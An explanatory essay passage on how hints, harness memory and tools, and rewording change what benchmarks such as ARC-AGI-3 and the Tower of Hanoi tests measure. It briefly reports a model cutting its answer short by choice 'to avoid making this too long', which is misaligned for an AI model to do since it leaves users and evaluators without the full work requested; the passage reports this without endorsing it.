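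The paragraphs had no consistent effect. They helped MiniMax, but Luna did worse with them than with declarations alone, and hardly better than with no hint. Perhaps the extra text distracted it, or Haiku described some functions badly, or the declarations run scored high by chance. A hint can evidently contain much of the solution without raising the score.

A separate experiment with DeepSeek seems to contradict this. On the same 68 tasks, it scored 42.6% when given names with both descriptions and 72.1% when given declarations with both descriptions. The 72.1% is more than double the 27.9% in the table, although the two hints nominally contain the same information.

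The researchers explain that the separate experiment laid out the descriptions differently, and they warn against comparing its rates with those in the table. The difference between the two versions is 30 tasks, more than the effect of any kind of content in the table. It would be wrong to credit the whole rise from 29.4% to 72.1% to the descriptions, because the layout seems to have changed too, and the descriptions didn't help DeepSeek in the other layout. Comparing 42.6% with 72.1% is safer, since both hints come from the separate experiment. This comparison suggests file paths and signatures help DeepSeek more when it is also told what each function should do.

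This weakens one of the paper's main claims, that descriptions raise the score by revealing the solution. Descriptions do reveal more of the solution, but whether they raise the score seems to depend on the model and the layout.

### Rating what a hint gives away

Scores don't measure how much of the solution a hint contains, so the researchers also had GPT 5.6 Luna rate each piece of information in the hints on three scales. Necessity (N) measures how hard the information would be to get without the reference solution, disclosure (D) measures how much of the solution it contains, and guidance (G) measures how far it directs the solver's actions.

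| Score | Necessity | Disclosure | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The issue report states it | What something is called, where it is, how to call it | States a fact |
| 1 | A search of the old code would find it | What the code does, seen from outside | Narrows down where to look |
| 2 | Convention makes it likely | How the code does it | Implies an approach or a series of steps |
| 3 | The author chose it freely | Close to a copy of the code | Gives an instruction to follow |

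Luna judged necessity without seeing the reference solution, then judged the other two with access to both the solution and the tests. The researchers then calculated a margin for each item, N − max(D, G), which is high when the solver needs the information and it reveals little of the solution.

Signatures had the best average margin, at 2.45, followed by names at 1.76. The one-sentence descriptions averaged 0.03 and the paragraphs −0.13. (These are averages of the separate margins, so they can differ from the margin of the average scores.)

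File paths did much worse than names, with an average margin of only 0.19. Their average necessity was 1.19, and their disclosure score was 0 because a path contains no part of the solution, but every path scored 1 for guidance because it tells the solver where to work. The scale doesn't distinguish between kinds of path. This scheme gives paths only for new files, such as Ansible's locale.py, where there is nothing to search for and the location is just another choice the author made. The path of an existing file that contains a bug would also score 1, even though it can spare the solver most of the search.

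The zero disclosure scores for names and signatures are less informative than they look, because the rating instructions assign 0 to names, locations and ways of calling a function on the ground that benchmarks already publish them. Names and signatures can still reveal a design. A solver who reads that Open Library needs separate functions to fetch, convert and stage a book's data has learned how someone else divided the problem, and a signature with a `preferences` argument suggests part of how the Ansible function works.

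Subtraction also gives the same score to harmless details and ones that give away the answer. A fact that the issue report already states scores 0 − 0 = 0, and a copy of code that the solver could never have guessed scores 3 − 3 = 0. The researchers call the margin a heuristic and don't treat it as a calibrated measure. Luna's ratings were also less stable for the descriptions, where they mattered most. It gave the same rating all three times for 94% of signatures, but for only about 42% of descriptions.

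Rating single sentences on the scales would justify a hint that the declaration-only policy leaves out. One example is "If the caller gives no preferences, choose C.utf8, then en_US.utf8, then C." If the issue report doesn't mention this order, the necessity is 3, because the author chose the order freely. The disclosure is 1, because the sentence describes what the function returns and not how it works, and the guidance is no higher. The margin is 2, better than the average name. The full hint also gives the command to run, which a solver could work out and the tests don't check. An evaluator who rated the two separately could keep the order and delete the command.

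## Changing the model's interface, memory and tools

An evaluator can help a model without changing the task description. The harness determines the form in which the model sees a problem, how much of its earlier work it can look back on, what it can compute and what standing advice it gets. Changing any of these may remove a handicap unrelated to the tested skill, or it may do part of the work the test is meant to measure.

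### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest is about how to submit a move.

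*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists four skills the benchmark is meant to test: exploring, working out the rules, working out the goal, and planning. Stating the exact goal was a clarification in the block-stacking problem, but here it would do part of the tested work for the player.

The Foundation still had to make sure that the games weren't merely confusing. It paid members of the public to play them at a test centre in San Francisco, ten people to a game, with no instructions. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first encounter with it. When many players got stuck at the same point, staff watched the replays and sent the game back to its developer. The first level of each game is deliberately easy so that it can serve as a tutorial. The designers therefore fixed confusing games by changing the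 games themselves, and players still had to work out the rules on their own.

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game was solved by some people. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score only 48%.

The Foundation scores each level by dividing a human baseline, roughly the median number of moves among people who finished the level, by the number of moves the model took, and squaring the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Thinking and running code don't count as moves, so nothing a harness does between moves counts against the score.

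ARC Prize's policy is to test humans and AI systems with the same procedure, so that neither benefits from extra information, context, strategy or answers. This policy is easy to apply to a sentence that reveals the goal but harder to apply to memory, because people have their own memory and a model has only what the harness stores for it.

### What the model sees

The harness can present a game's grid as 4,096 numbers or as a picture. Both contain the same information, but a maze is much easier to see in a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested several presentations of the opening level of one game, ls20, on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the numbers, the model kept bumping into walls and ran out of moves after 200 to 300. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 moves. A written breakdown of the terrain, gauges and colours brought this to 12, and letting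 the model write Python programs brought it to 6. The human baseline was about 10.

Banwait ran only one trial of each, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between failing after 200 moves and finishing within 24 is probably real. The picture contained no information about the game that was missing from the numbers, and human testers saw a picture too, so showing it to the model removes a handicap in a test of reasoning.

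Banwait's second experiment used a harder level of the same game. With screenshots alone, the model spent all its moves on objects that did nothing. With a briefing that explained what each object was, how it behaved and how it depended on the others, the model finished in 6 moves. The briefing supplied rules that a player is supposed to discover, so the result shows that the model could plan once someone else had done the exploring. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and that faulty perception had held it back, but better perception would not have shown the model what a switch does before it pressed one.

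Nobody can write such briefings for undisclosed games, so Banwait built a harness that produces its own. It separates what a program can measure in the grid, such as which areas connect and which shapes match, from guesses about what an object is for. It labels these guesses as such and suggests a single move to test each one. On 23 further games, the harness reconstructed every grid correctly, but its guesses from a single frame were right only 6% to 50% of the time.

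The measurements mostly replace perception, which the Foundation says is not meant to be the main difficulty. The guesses give more help, because a list of hypotheses about an unfamiliar game, each with an experiment attached, is a large part of what an explorer has to come up with, even if half the hypotheses are wrong. Labelling them as guesses makes them less misleading, but they are still scaffolding for this test.

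Later models can do without the picture. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the grid as text, and Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 97.4% on the 25 public games, counting the better run where there were two. Fable 5 could use code to read the grid, so code may have served the same purpose as the picture did for Gemini.

### What the model remembers

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which seemed low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attributed much of the low score to the harness.

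Models of this kind reason privately before they reply. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and the short notes with them, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One frame of the game takes about 4,096 characters, so at most 42 frames fit, and a game can take hundreds of moves.

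Bigio and Sanders changed both settings. They kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. The official 7.8% comes from a separate set of games that the Foundation keeps back for testing. They don't give a score for each setting alone, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. They also noticed that Sol reasoned for less time before each move, because it no longer had to work out the game again every turn.

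OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize then found an even larger gap in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. It used two harnesses on the held-back games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra meant preserving its hidden reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

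| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The figures usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. More thinking generally helped a lot with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. That fits what Bigio and Sanders saw in Sol: thinking harder can partly make up for the loss of a model's earlier conclusions, but isn't needed when the model still has them.

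The bottom row is odd because Astra did better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, a result that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes. It also complicates the explanation that the adapter helps by preserving hidden reasoning. If the model does no hidden reasoning, there should be little or none to preserve, yet the adapter still added more than 60 points. At that setting, the gain presumably came from compaction or from some other difference in how the adapter keeps the conversation.

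TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

One interpretation of the gap between the harnesses, OpenAI's, is that the Standard harness creates an obstacle by withholding the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning in view, and its products run them that way. A human tester who works out that a switch opens a door still remembers it after the next keypress. The adapter gives the model a similar memory without adding facts about the game, so on this view the higher score reflects an ability the model already had.

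On the other interpretation, the adapter handles memory management that the model is supposed to do itself in the test. ARC Prize says the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with that. Astra's notes show that this takes some skill. In one game, Astra invented a compact notation for the lengths of several moving arms, the positions of the buttons that controlled them, and the planned order of presses.

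Fox and colleagues have some evidence on how much a model's skill at choosing what to record matters. They gave GPT-5.5 a coding harness in which it could keep any notes and files it liked, and it scored 24.0% on the public games. When the harness also recorded every move and resulting grid in a log that the model could search, it scored 41.2%. The log contained only what the model had already seen, but the model no longer had to judge in advance which details would matter later. Erasing the model's own files after every call lowered its score by about four points without the log and by almost nothing with it, so the log had largely replaced the notes.

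The log helped most in games where the current grid doesn't reveal the rules. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks at once through something like a maze, the average over five runs rose from 34.2% to 100%. But the log is much better than human memory. Some logs ran to more than 320,000 lines, and no tester in San Francisco could have consulted a perfect record of every earlier position. Under ARC Prize's policy, a complete log is harder to justify than the adapter.

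If the test is meant to measure how well a model learns an unfamiliar game, the first interpretation seems better. The adapter brings the model closer to the conditions in which people played, and it contains no advance information about which facts will matter in a given game. But ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so outsiders have to infer from the scores what that reasoning contributes. If the test is also meant to measure whether a model can play using only notes it has chosen itself, the adapter does some of the work being tested, and only the Standard score is suitable.

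ARC Prize decided to publish both scores and label the harness for each. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, had already granted during the Sol dispute that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

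Publishing both also matters for ranking. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these more recent scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. If that is its adapter score, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter and Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness. The adapter scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models well, but the Standard scores still distinguish them.

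### What the harness computes

A model with a code interpreter can find a route through a maze by writing a search program instead of tracing the route itself. Fox and colleagues tested how much this adds by giving GPT-5.5 the full log and then more and more ways to use it:

| Tools available with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and searching text | 27.2% |
| The above and Python | 38.3% |
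| The above and writing and editing files | 41.2% |

When GPT-5.5 could only read the log, it did no better than when it had all of the tools but no log. Most of the improvement came from Python. A perfect record seems to be of little use to a model that can't process it, so a "memory" score for such a system partly measures computation.

The work an interpreter takes over from the model depends on who writes the program. In tu93, a maze game with guards, GPT-6 Astra wrote one program to find routes, a second for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. It had to discover how the guards behave before it could write code to predict their patrols. The interpreter then did the searching, which is part of planning, but Astra had explored the game and worked out its rules. A ready-made maze solver would have taken over more of the work,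 because its presence alone would have revealed that the game was a maze.

The scoring rule makes this help especially valuable. Once a model has programmed a copy of the game, it can try thousands of moves in the copy and make only the best ones in the real game. In m0r0, GPT-5.5 used such a copy to find routes of more than 50 moves. Human testers had no interpreter or notepad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results with Fox and colleagues' harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools. ARC Prize keeps extra tools off by default in its own tests and says it will disclose any it turns on.

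For other purposes, the interpreter would be part of the normal working conditions. An employer who wants to know whether an agent can automate a task would learn little from testing it without its programming tools. But solving the task with those tools is a different skill from the one the human testers showed, and a claim that the agent beat them requires testing it under the same conditions.

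### What the harness suggests

A harness can also contain advice that the model receives in every game. WorldModeler, built for GPT-5.5, has a prompt of about 600 lines with instructions to write a simulator of each game and keep it up to date. Arcgentica, from the company Symbolica, divides the work among four assistants called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver, under a coordinator. Three of those names come close to skills that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. The names don't reveal the rules of any game, but the arrangement has the model explore first, form a theory, test it and then plan. Cybench's guided mode provides the same kind of decomposition, and a player without it has to realise unaided that a theory needs testing.

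Perhaps surprisingly, this advice doesn't seem to have been worth much once a model had good memory and tools. Fox and colleagues' prompt is only about 30 lines long and uses no assistants. With a limit of 500 moves per game, it compares as follows:

| Model | Fox and colleagues | More elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.2% | 45.1% (WorldModeler) |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.4% | 39.0% (Arcgentica) |

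Chance could produce differences of three or four points, since WorldModeler and Arcgentica each have only one published run per game. The harnesses also differ in more than their advice. For example, only WorldModeler used images. Still, if performance depended mainly on the long prompt, WorldModeler should have been further ahead.

Advice is a more serious problem when it comes from someone who has played the games. As an extreme example, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves, to show that scores on the public games can be worthless as evidence of general ability. The Foundation keeps those scores off the official leaderboard.

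The Foundation's best-known example is less extreme. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried them on the rest of the public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the one Fox and colleagues built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concludes that engineered harnesses do well on games their builders have seen, but that this success doesn't carry over to unseen games.

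The two scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games that the builders had worked with, and a jump from 0% to 97.1% on a game they hadn't used suggests, if anything, that the help carried over. The contrast shows that the same harness can be decisive in one game and useless in another, so it shouldn't be judged by a single game. Showing that it was tailored to the three familiar games would require comparing results on those games with results on the others.

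The Foundation also attributes the Duke team's success to a "handcrafted strategy", but it describes the harness as a tool that lets the model search its past moves with Python, which helps with memory and computation. If that description is complete, the model still had to find its own strategy for TR87. Whether the help was fair then depends on the arguments about logs and interpreters.

### Gemini's Pokémon games

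Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had all four kinds of help in 2025, when it finished the 1996 role-playing game Pokémon Blue on a public video stream. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the harness. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes two complete runs, one of 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness, and a second of 406.5 hours with the harness fixed. The first run therefore can't show what the model could do with any one set of aids, but it does show which aids Zhang thought the model needed as he watched it play.

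Gemini had trouble reading the Game Boy screen, so the harness gave it information from the game's memory as text. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the model did about as well as before. In a test of long-range planning, the text removes a handicap, since a person playing normally can see where the walls and doors are. But if the test is whether a model can play from the screen, the harness is doing part of the task by reading the screen for the model.

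The harness also built a map as Gemini explored, saving each tile the player came across and leaving unexplored areas blank. A complete map would have shown the model where to go and made exploration unnecessary. Even the partial map spared Gemini the work of remembering where it had been. Human players have to do that themselves, and it is a good part of the difficulty in a game full of caves and mazes. The map is therefore scaffolding if the run is used as evidence about memory or navigation, but closer to a notebook if the run is used as evidence about strategy, though the harness filled it in automatically and without mistakes.

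One helper agent found paths, and another worked out how to push boulders into place in Victory Road, a late dungeon. Both were further copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with their own prompts, so the reasoning was still the model's. The boulder agent's prompt explained how boulders move and how to check that a route works. In a planning test, explaining the movement would be a clarification because it defines the legal moves, but a Pokémon player normally learns it by pushing boulders. The advice on checking a route is a method hint. By providing a boulder agent at all, Zhang also separated a hard puzzle from the rest of the game and let the model start on it fresh, without everything else Gemini was keeping track of.

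On his stream's page, Zhang wrote that he gave no walkthroughs or instructions for particular challenges. The closest he came was advice about a bug. In the villains' hideout, a defeated guard gives up the lift key only if the player speaks to him again, so Zhang told Gemini to speak to him twice. The makers changed this in a later version, Pokémon Yellow.

The advice can reasonably be called a repair, because a player who has beaten the guard has done what the game is supposed to require, and planning skill doesn't reveal that the player must speak to him again. But it also tells Gemini what to do next. Players of the original cartridge got the key by going back and trying again, and an evaluator might want to know whether a stuck agent would show the same persistence. Zhang could have given away less by changing the game so that the guard drops the key when he loses, as he does in Yellow.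 Gemini would then have had to work out that it needed the key, find the guard and beat him, without being told that he mattered.

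## Rewording that changes the skill being tested

Hints and harnesses give the solver something extra, but rewording can change the work needed to solve a task without adding anything to it or changing the correct answers. Decades before anyone tested a language model, psychologists measured how large this effect can be.

### Monsters and globes

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs, one holding a pile of disks with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the pile to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote the three-disk version as two stories about three monsters of different sizes with three globes of different sizes.

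In one story, the monsters pass the globes to one another. A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger, and no monster may receive a globe smaller than one it already holds. In the other, each monster keeps its globe but can shrink or expand it. If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe, and no monster may make its globe the same size as a larger monster's.

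In the passing story, the monsters correspond to the pegs and the globes to the disks, with the large globe corresponding to the small disk. In the changing story, the monsters correspond to the disks and the three sizes to the pegs. Each version has the same 27 positions and the same moves between them. If the starting positions and goals match, a solution to one version translates directly into a solution to the others.

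People took about twice as long over the changing story as over the passing story. Kenneth Kotovsky then joined Hayes and Simon to test more versions. In *Why are some problems hard?* (1985), they reported that the hardest version took 16 times as long, on average, as the easiest, the ordinary puzzle with disks and pegs. The problem spaces had the same size and shape, so the extra time can't have come from more possibilities to search.

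Much of the extra effort seems to have gone into applying the rules. With a real pile of disks, people can see which disk is on top. In the story where monsters change the sizes of their globes, checking a single move means finding the globes that are the same size, comparing the monsters holding them, imagining the new size and comparing again, which leaves little memory for planning. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* describes a computer model with tightly limited working memory that reproduces several features of people's behavior on these puzzles. When later experimenters let people rearrange the pieces on a computer screen instead of working on paper, people solved the hard versions faster, and the gap between the hard and easy versions shrank.

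An evaluator who wants to test planning could reasonably replace the monsters with disks, because the solver still has to find the moves. But if the test is whether a solver can turn awkward rules into a convenient picture, replacing the monsters with disks would give away the answer.

### Percentages and counts

Another kind of rewording removes arithmetic from the task. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses a problem about breast cancer screening. Of women screened at age forty, 1% have cancer. The chance of a positive result is 80% for a woman with cancer and 9.6% for a woman without it. The task is to find the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

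The solver has to weight each chance by the size of the group it applies to:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

In an earlier study, 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because the physicians ignored how rare the disease is.

When the same problem is written with counts, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer. Eight of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the other 990, so the answer is 8 / (8 + 95), or 8 out of 103. The counts already give the results of two multiplications, 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 8 and 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.096 ≈ 95, so the solver doesn't have to do them.

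Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested two percentage versions and two count versions of a series of such problems on people with no training in the formula. They counted a solution as correct only if the number was right and the written working showed a valid way of getting it.

| Version | Figures for the screening problem | Arithmetic left to do | Correct solutions, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 1%, 80%, 9.6% | The full formula | 16% |
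| Percentages, already combined | 0.8% have cancer and test positive; 10.3% test positive | 0.8 / 10.3 | 28% |
| Counts | 10 of 1,000; 8 of 10; 95 of 990 | 8 / (8 + 95) | 46% |
| Counts, already combined | 8 of 1,000 have cancer and test positive; 103 of 1,000 test positive | 8 / 103 | 50% |

Physicians benefited too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians' answers were correct with counts, against about 10% with percentages.

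Less arithmetic can't explain the whole improvement. People did better with the ordinary counts, which require an addition and a division, than with the combined percentages, which require only a division. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think that human minds evolved to learn from counted cases, long before percentages existed. Steven Sloman and colleagues argued instead, in *Frequency illusions and other fallacies* (2003), that counts help because they make it obvious which groups are part of others, as the 8 women are part of the 103. On this view, percentages should help just as much if the wording makes the groups equally clear.

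The question also changed. In the percentage versions, readers give the probability that one woman has cancer. In the count versions, they read about a new group of women who all tested positive and fill in how many have cancer as "___ out of ___". This wording shows which group to divide by, and choosing the wrong group is a common mistake. That part of the rewrite looks like a clarification, since it corrects a misreading of the question.

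Removing the multiplications, however, changes the skill being tested. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that someone working from counts can safely ignore the base rate. A reader could skip the line about 10 women in 1,000 and still get 8 / 103. The original problem had become famous for exposing base-rate neglect, but the count version can't expose it because ignoring the base rate no longer leads to a wrong answer.

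Gigerenzer and Hoffrage would reply that the percentages were the unfair test, since a pocket calculator that produces garbage when fed Roman numerals may still be able to multiply. They are right that the count version reveals an ability the percentages hid. But that is the ability to reason from counted cases, and a patient reading a leaflet full of percentages needs to reason from percentages. Even with counts, only 24% of people solved such problems in a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, compared with 4% with percentages.

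### Drinkers and vowels

Peter Wason's selection task, from 1966, uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The solver has to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually about one person in ten gets it right. Many choose E and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

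Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) changed the rule to one their students in Florida knew well, that a person drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stood for four people and showed "beer", "cola", "22" and "16". Almost three-quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None of them solved a version with letters and numbers.

Familiarity with bars isn't the whole explanation. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) used a rule with no familiar content: anyone who takes action A must first satisfy precondition P. When they asked people to check whether others were obeying it, 61% chose correctly, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. People seem to have done better largely because the rule was a permission.

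Psychologists disagree about what this means. People may understand the same task better when it is about permissions, because they can see what a violation would look like. Cheng and Holyoak held a version of this view. They argued that people learn general patterns for reasoning about permissions, and that these patterns happen to pick out the logically correct cards.

Leda Cosmides (1989) argued that people were instead looking for cheats. She told participants about a tribe in which only tattooed men may eat cassava root, then reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Only a tattooed man who doesn't eat cassava would break the reversed rule. Most people chose to check the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo, which is how to catch a cheat but the wrong answer to the question as written. Cheng and Holyoak could reply that readers took the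 reversed rule as a clumsy statement of the original permission and reasoned correctly about that.

Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen, in *A little logic goes a long way* (2004), traced the difference to what is in doubt. With letters and numbers, the rule itself may be false, so if the E has an odd number on the back, the rule is refuted and there is no need to turn the 7. People they interviewed worried about this, and about whether the rule allowed exceptions. With the drinkers, nobody doubts the rule. Each person either obeys it or doesn't, so the others still need checking after one offender is found.

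The drinking version is a different task from the letter version, even though their logically correct cards correspond one for one. To solve the letter version, a person has to work out from the word "if" what would refute the rule, then find the cards whose hidden sides could do so. Anyone who has watched a barman ask for identification already knows what breaks the drinking rule, so a high score on that version is poor evidence that someone can reason about "if" in general.

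### Listing every move

In June 2025, researchers at Apple also used the Tower of Hanoi to test models that reason at length before answering (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). They told models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. A single illegal move failed the whole attempt. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. Models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks they scored close to zero. The researchers called this a collapse and took it as a sign of fundamental limits on the models' reasoning.

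Adding a disk leaves the rules alone but doubles the writing. To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

which comes to 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The method is the same for any number of disks, so a solver that understands it has nothing new to discover at ten.

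Even a small error rate can then look like a sudden loss of ability. A solver that knows the method and gets each move right 99% of the time would produce a perfect list about 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost never with ten. The Apple data partly fit this, since the first wrong move in ten-disk attempts typically came at around move 100, the average for a 1% error rate. But Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks, though it had got past move 100 with ten, so its error rate can't have been constant. Random slips don't account for everything either, because DeepSeek-R1 did no better when the researchers turned off the randomness in its choice of words.

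Dubach, in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, quotes software engineer Sean Goedecke's objection that eight disks and ten disks aren't comparable tests. Goedecke argues that a model may work through the algorithm for eight disks but try to avoid doing so for ten. Shojaee and colleagues did find that models wrote less reasoning beyond the point of collapse, although they had plenty of room for more. Gary Marcus, who thought the results devastating for language models, conceded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that many people also go wrong with eight disks.

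### Supplying the procedure, or asking for a program

Shojaee and colleagues also added the method to the prompt as a short recursive procedure. Performance still collapsed at about the same number of disks. This surprised the researchers, because following a procedure ought to be easier than finding one. It is less surprising if the models already knew the procedure, because the hint would then have added nothing new.

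They tested that explanation on a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping. A row of red checkers faces a row of blue ones across a single gap, and the two colours must swap places. A checker can slide into the gap or jump over one opposing checker, but it can't move backwards. Supplying a procedure didn't help there either, and the researchers concluded that models have a general difficulty carrying out steps.

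This is weak evidence because the procedure supplied for Checker Jumping was to try every possible move and back up from dead ends. It doesn't specify which move to prefer, so the model still had to search, and anyone who had read the rules could have thought of trying everything. The Hanoi procedure, by contrast, determines every move.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, changed what the models had to produce. It asked for a Lua program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, but the program takes only a few lines. Lawsen reports very high accuracy from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

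The three requests require different work:

| Request | Find or recall a procedure | Write it as a program | Carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every move | yes | no | yes |
| List every move, using the supplied procedure | no | no | yes |
| Write a program that prints the moves | yes | yes | no |

The models failed both requests that made them carry out a long procedure and did well on the one that left this to a computer. Together, the two sides' results show that the models could produce the procedure but couldn't follow it reliably for hundreds of moves. Researchers still disagree about whether following it is part of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues compare their ban on tools to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Lawrence Chan asked why anyone should judge a language model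 on its own when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter.

Neither request shows that a model can find the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues point out that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the models' training data. A model could pass Lawsen's test by reciting a textbook function, even if it couldn't solve a new puzzle of the same difficulty. Testing that ability would require a puzzle with no published solution.

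### Corrections and newer models

Both papers changed after publication. Lawsen's original version argued that the models failed because they ran out of space, but it assumed that they rewrote the whole list of moves at every step, and readers pointed out that they didn't. The corrected estimate is about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve disks, but the models had failed at eight or nine. Lawsen now argues that the models cut their answers short by choice, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This explains some incomplete lists, but not the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found early in the lists.

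*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated some of the Apple experiments. According to The Decoder, the researchers divided the Hanoi puzzle into smaller parts so that a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro never had to write the whole solution at once. This worked reasonably well with up to seven disks but failed with eight or more, so the length of the solution alone does not seem to have been the obstacle.

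Lawsen was right about a different puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple researchers had scored models as failing these cases. Their revised paper leaves them out, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks. It keeps the main conclusion because models mostly failed River Crossing even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

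Lawsen later said the reply was meant as obvious satire but had been taken seriously (Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the reply as full of errors. But River Crossing with six pairs is impossible to solve, regardless of what Lawsen intended.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplies a more convenient rule than Apple's. The model writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1 identifies the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. A solver following the recursive procedure has to remember unfinished subtasks, but with this rule it needs only the move number and the positions of the disks. The prompt supplies the method and asks for only the first 30 moves of a ten-disk puzzle, so the model doesn't have to find a method or write a very long answer. The paper attributes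 the remaining failures to small errors that accumulate.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, also supplied the best strategy and asked the model for one move at a time, each from the current position. They checked separately whether the model chose the right move and whether it updated the position correctly. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong on at most 8% of attempts at any step. Most of its errors were wrong moves, even though the strategy was in the prompt. Carrying out a procedure therefore includes some judgment about what it requires next.

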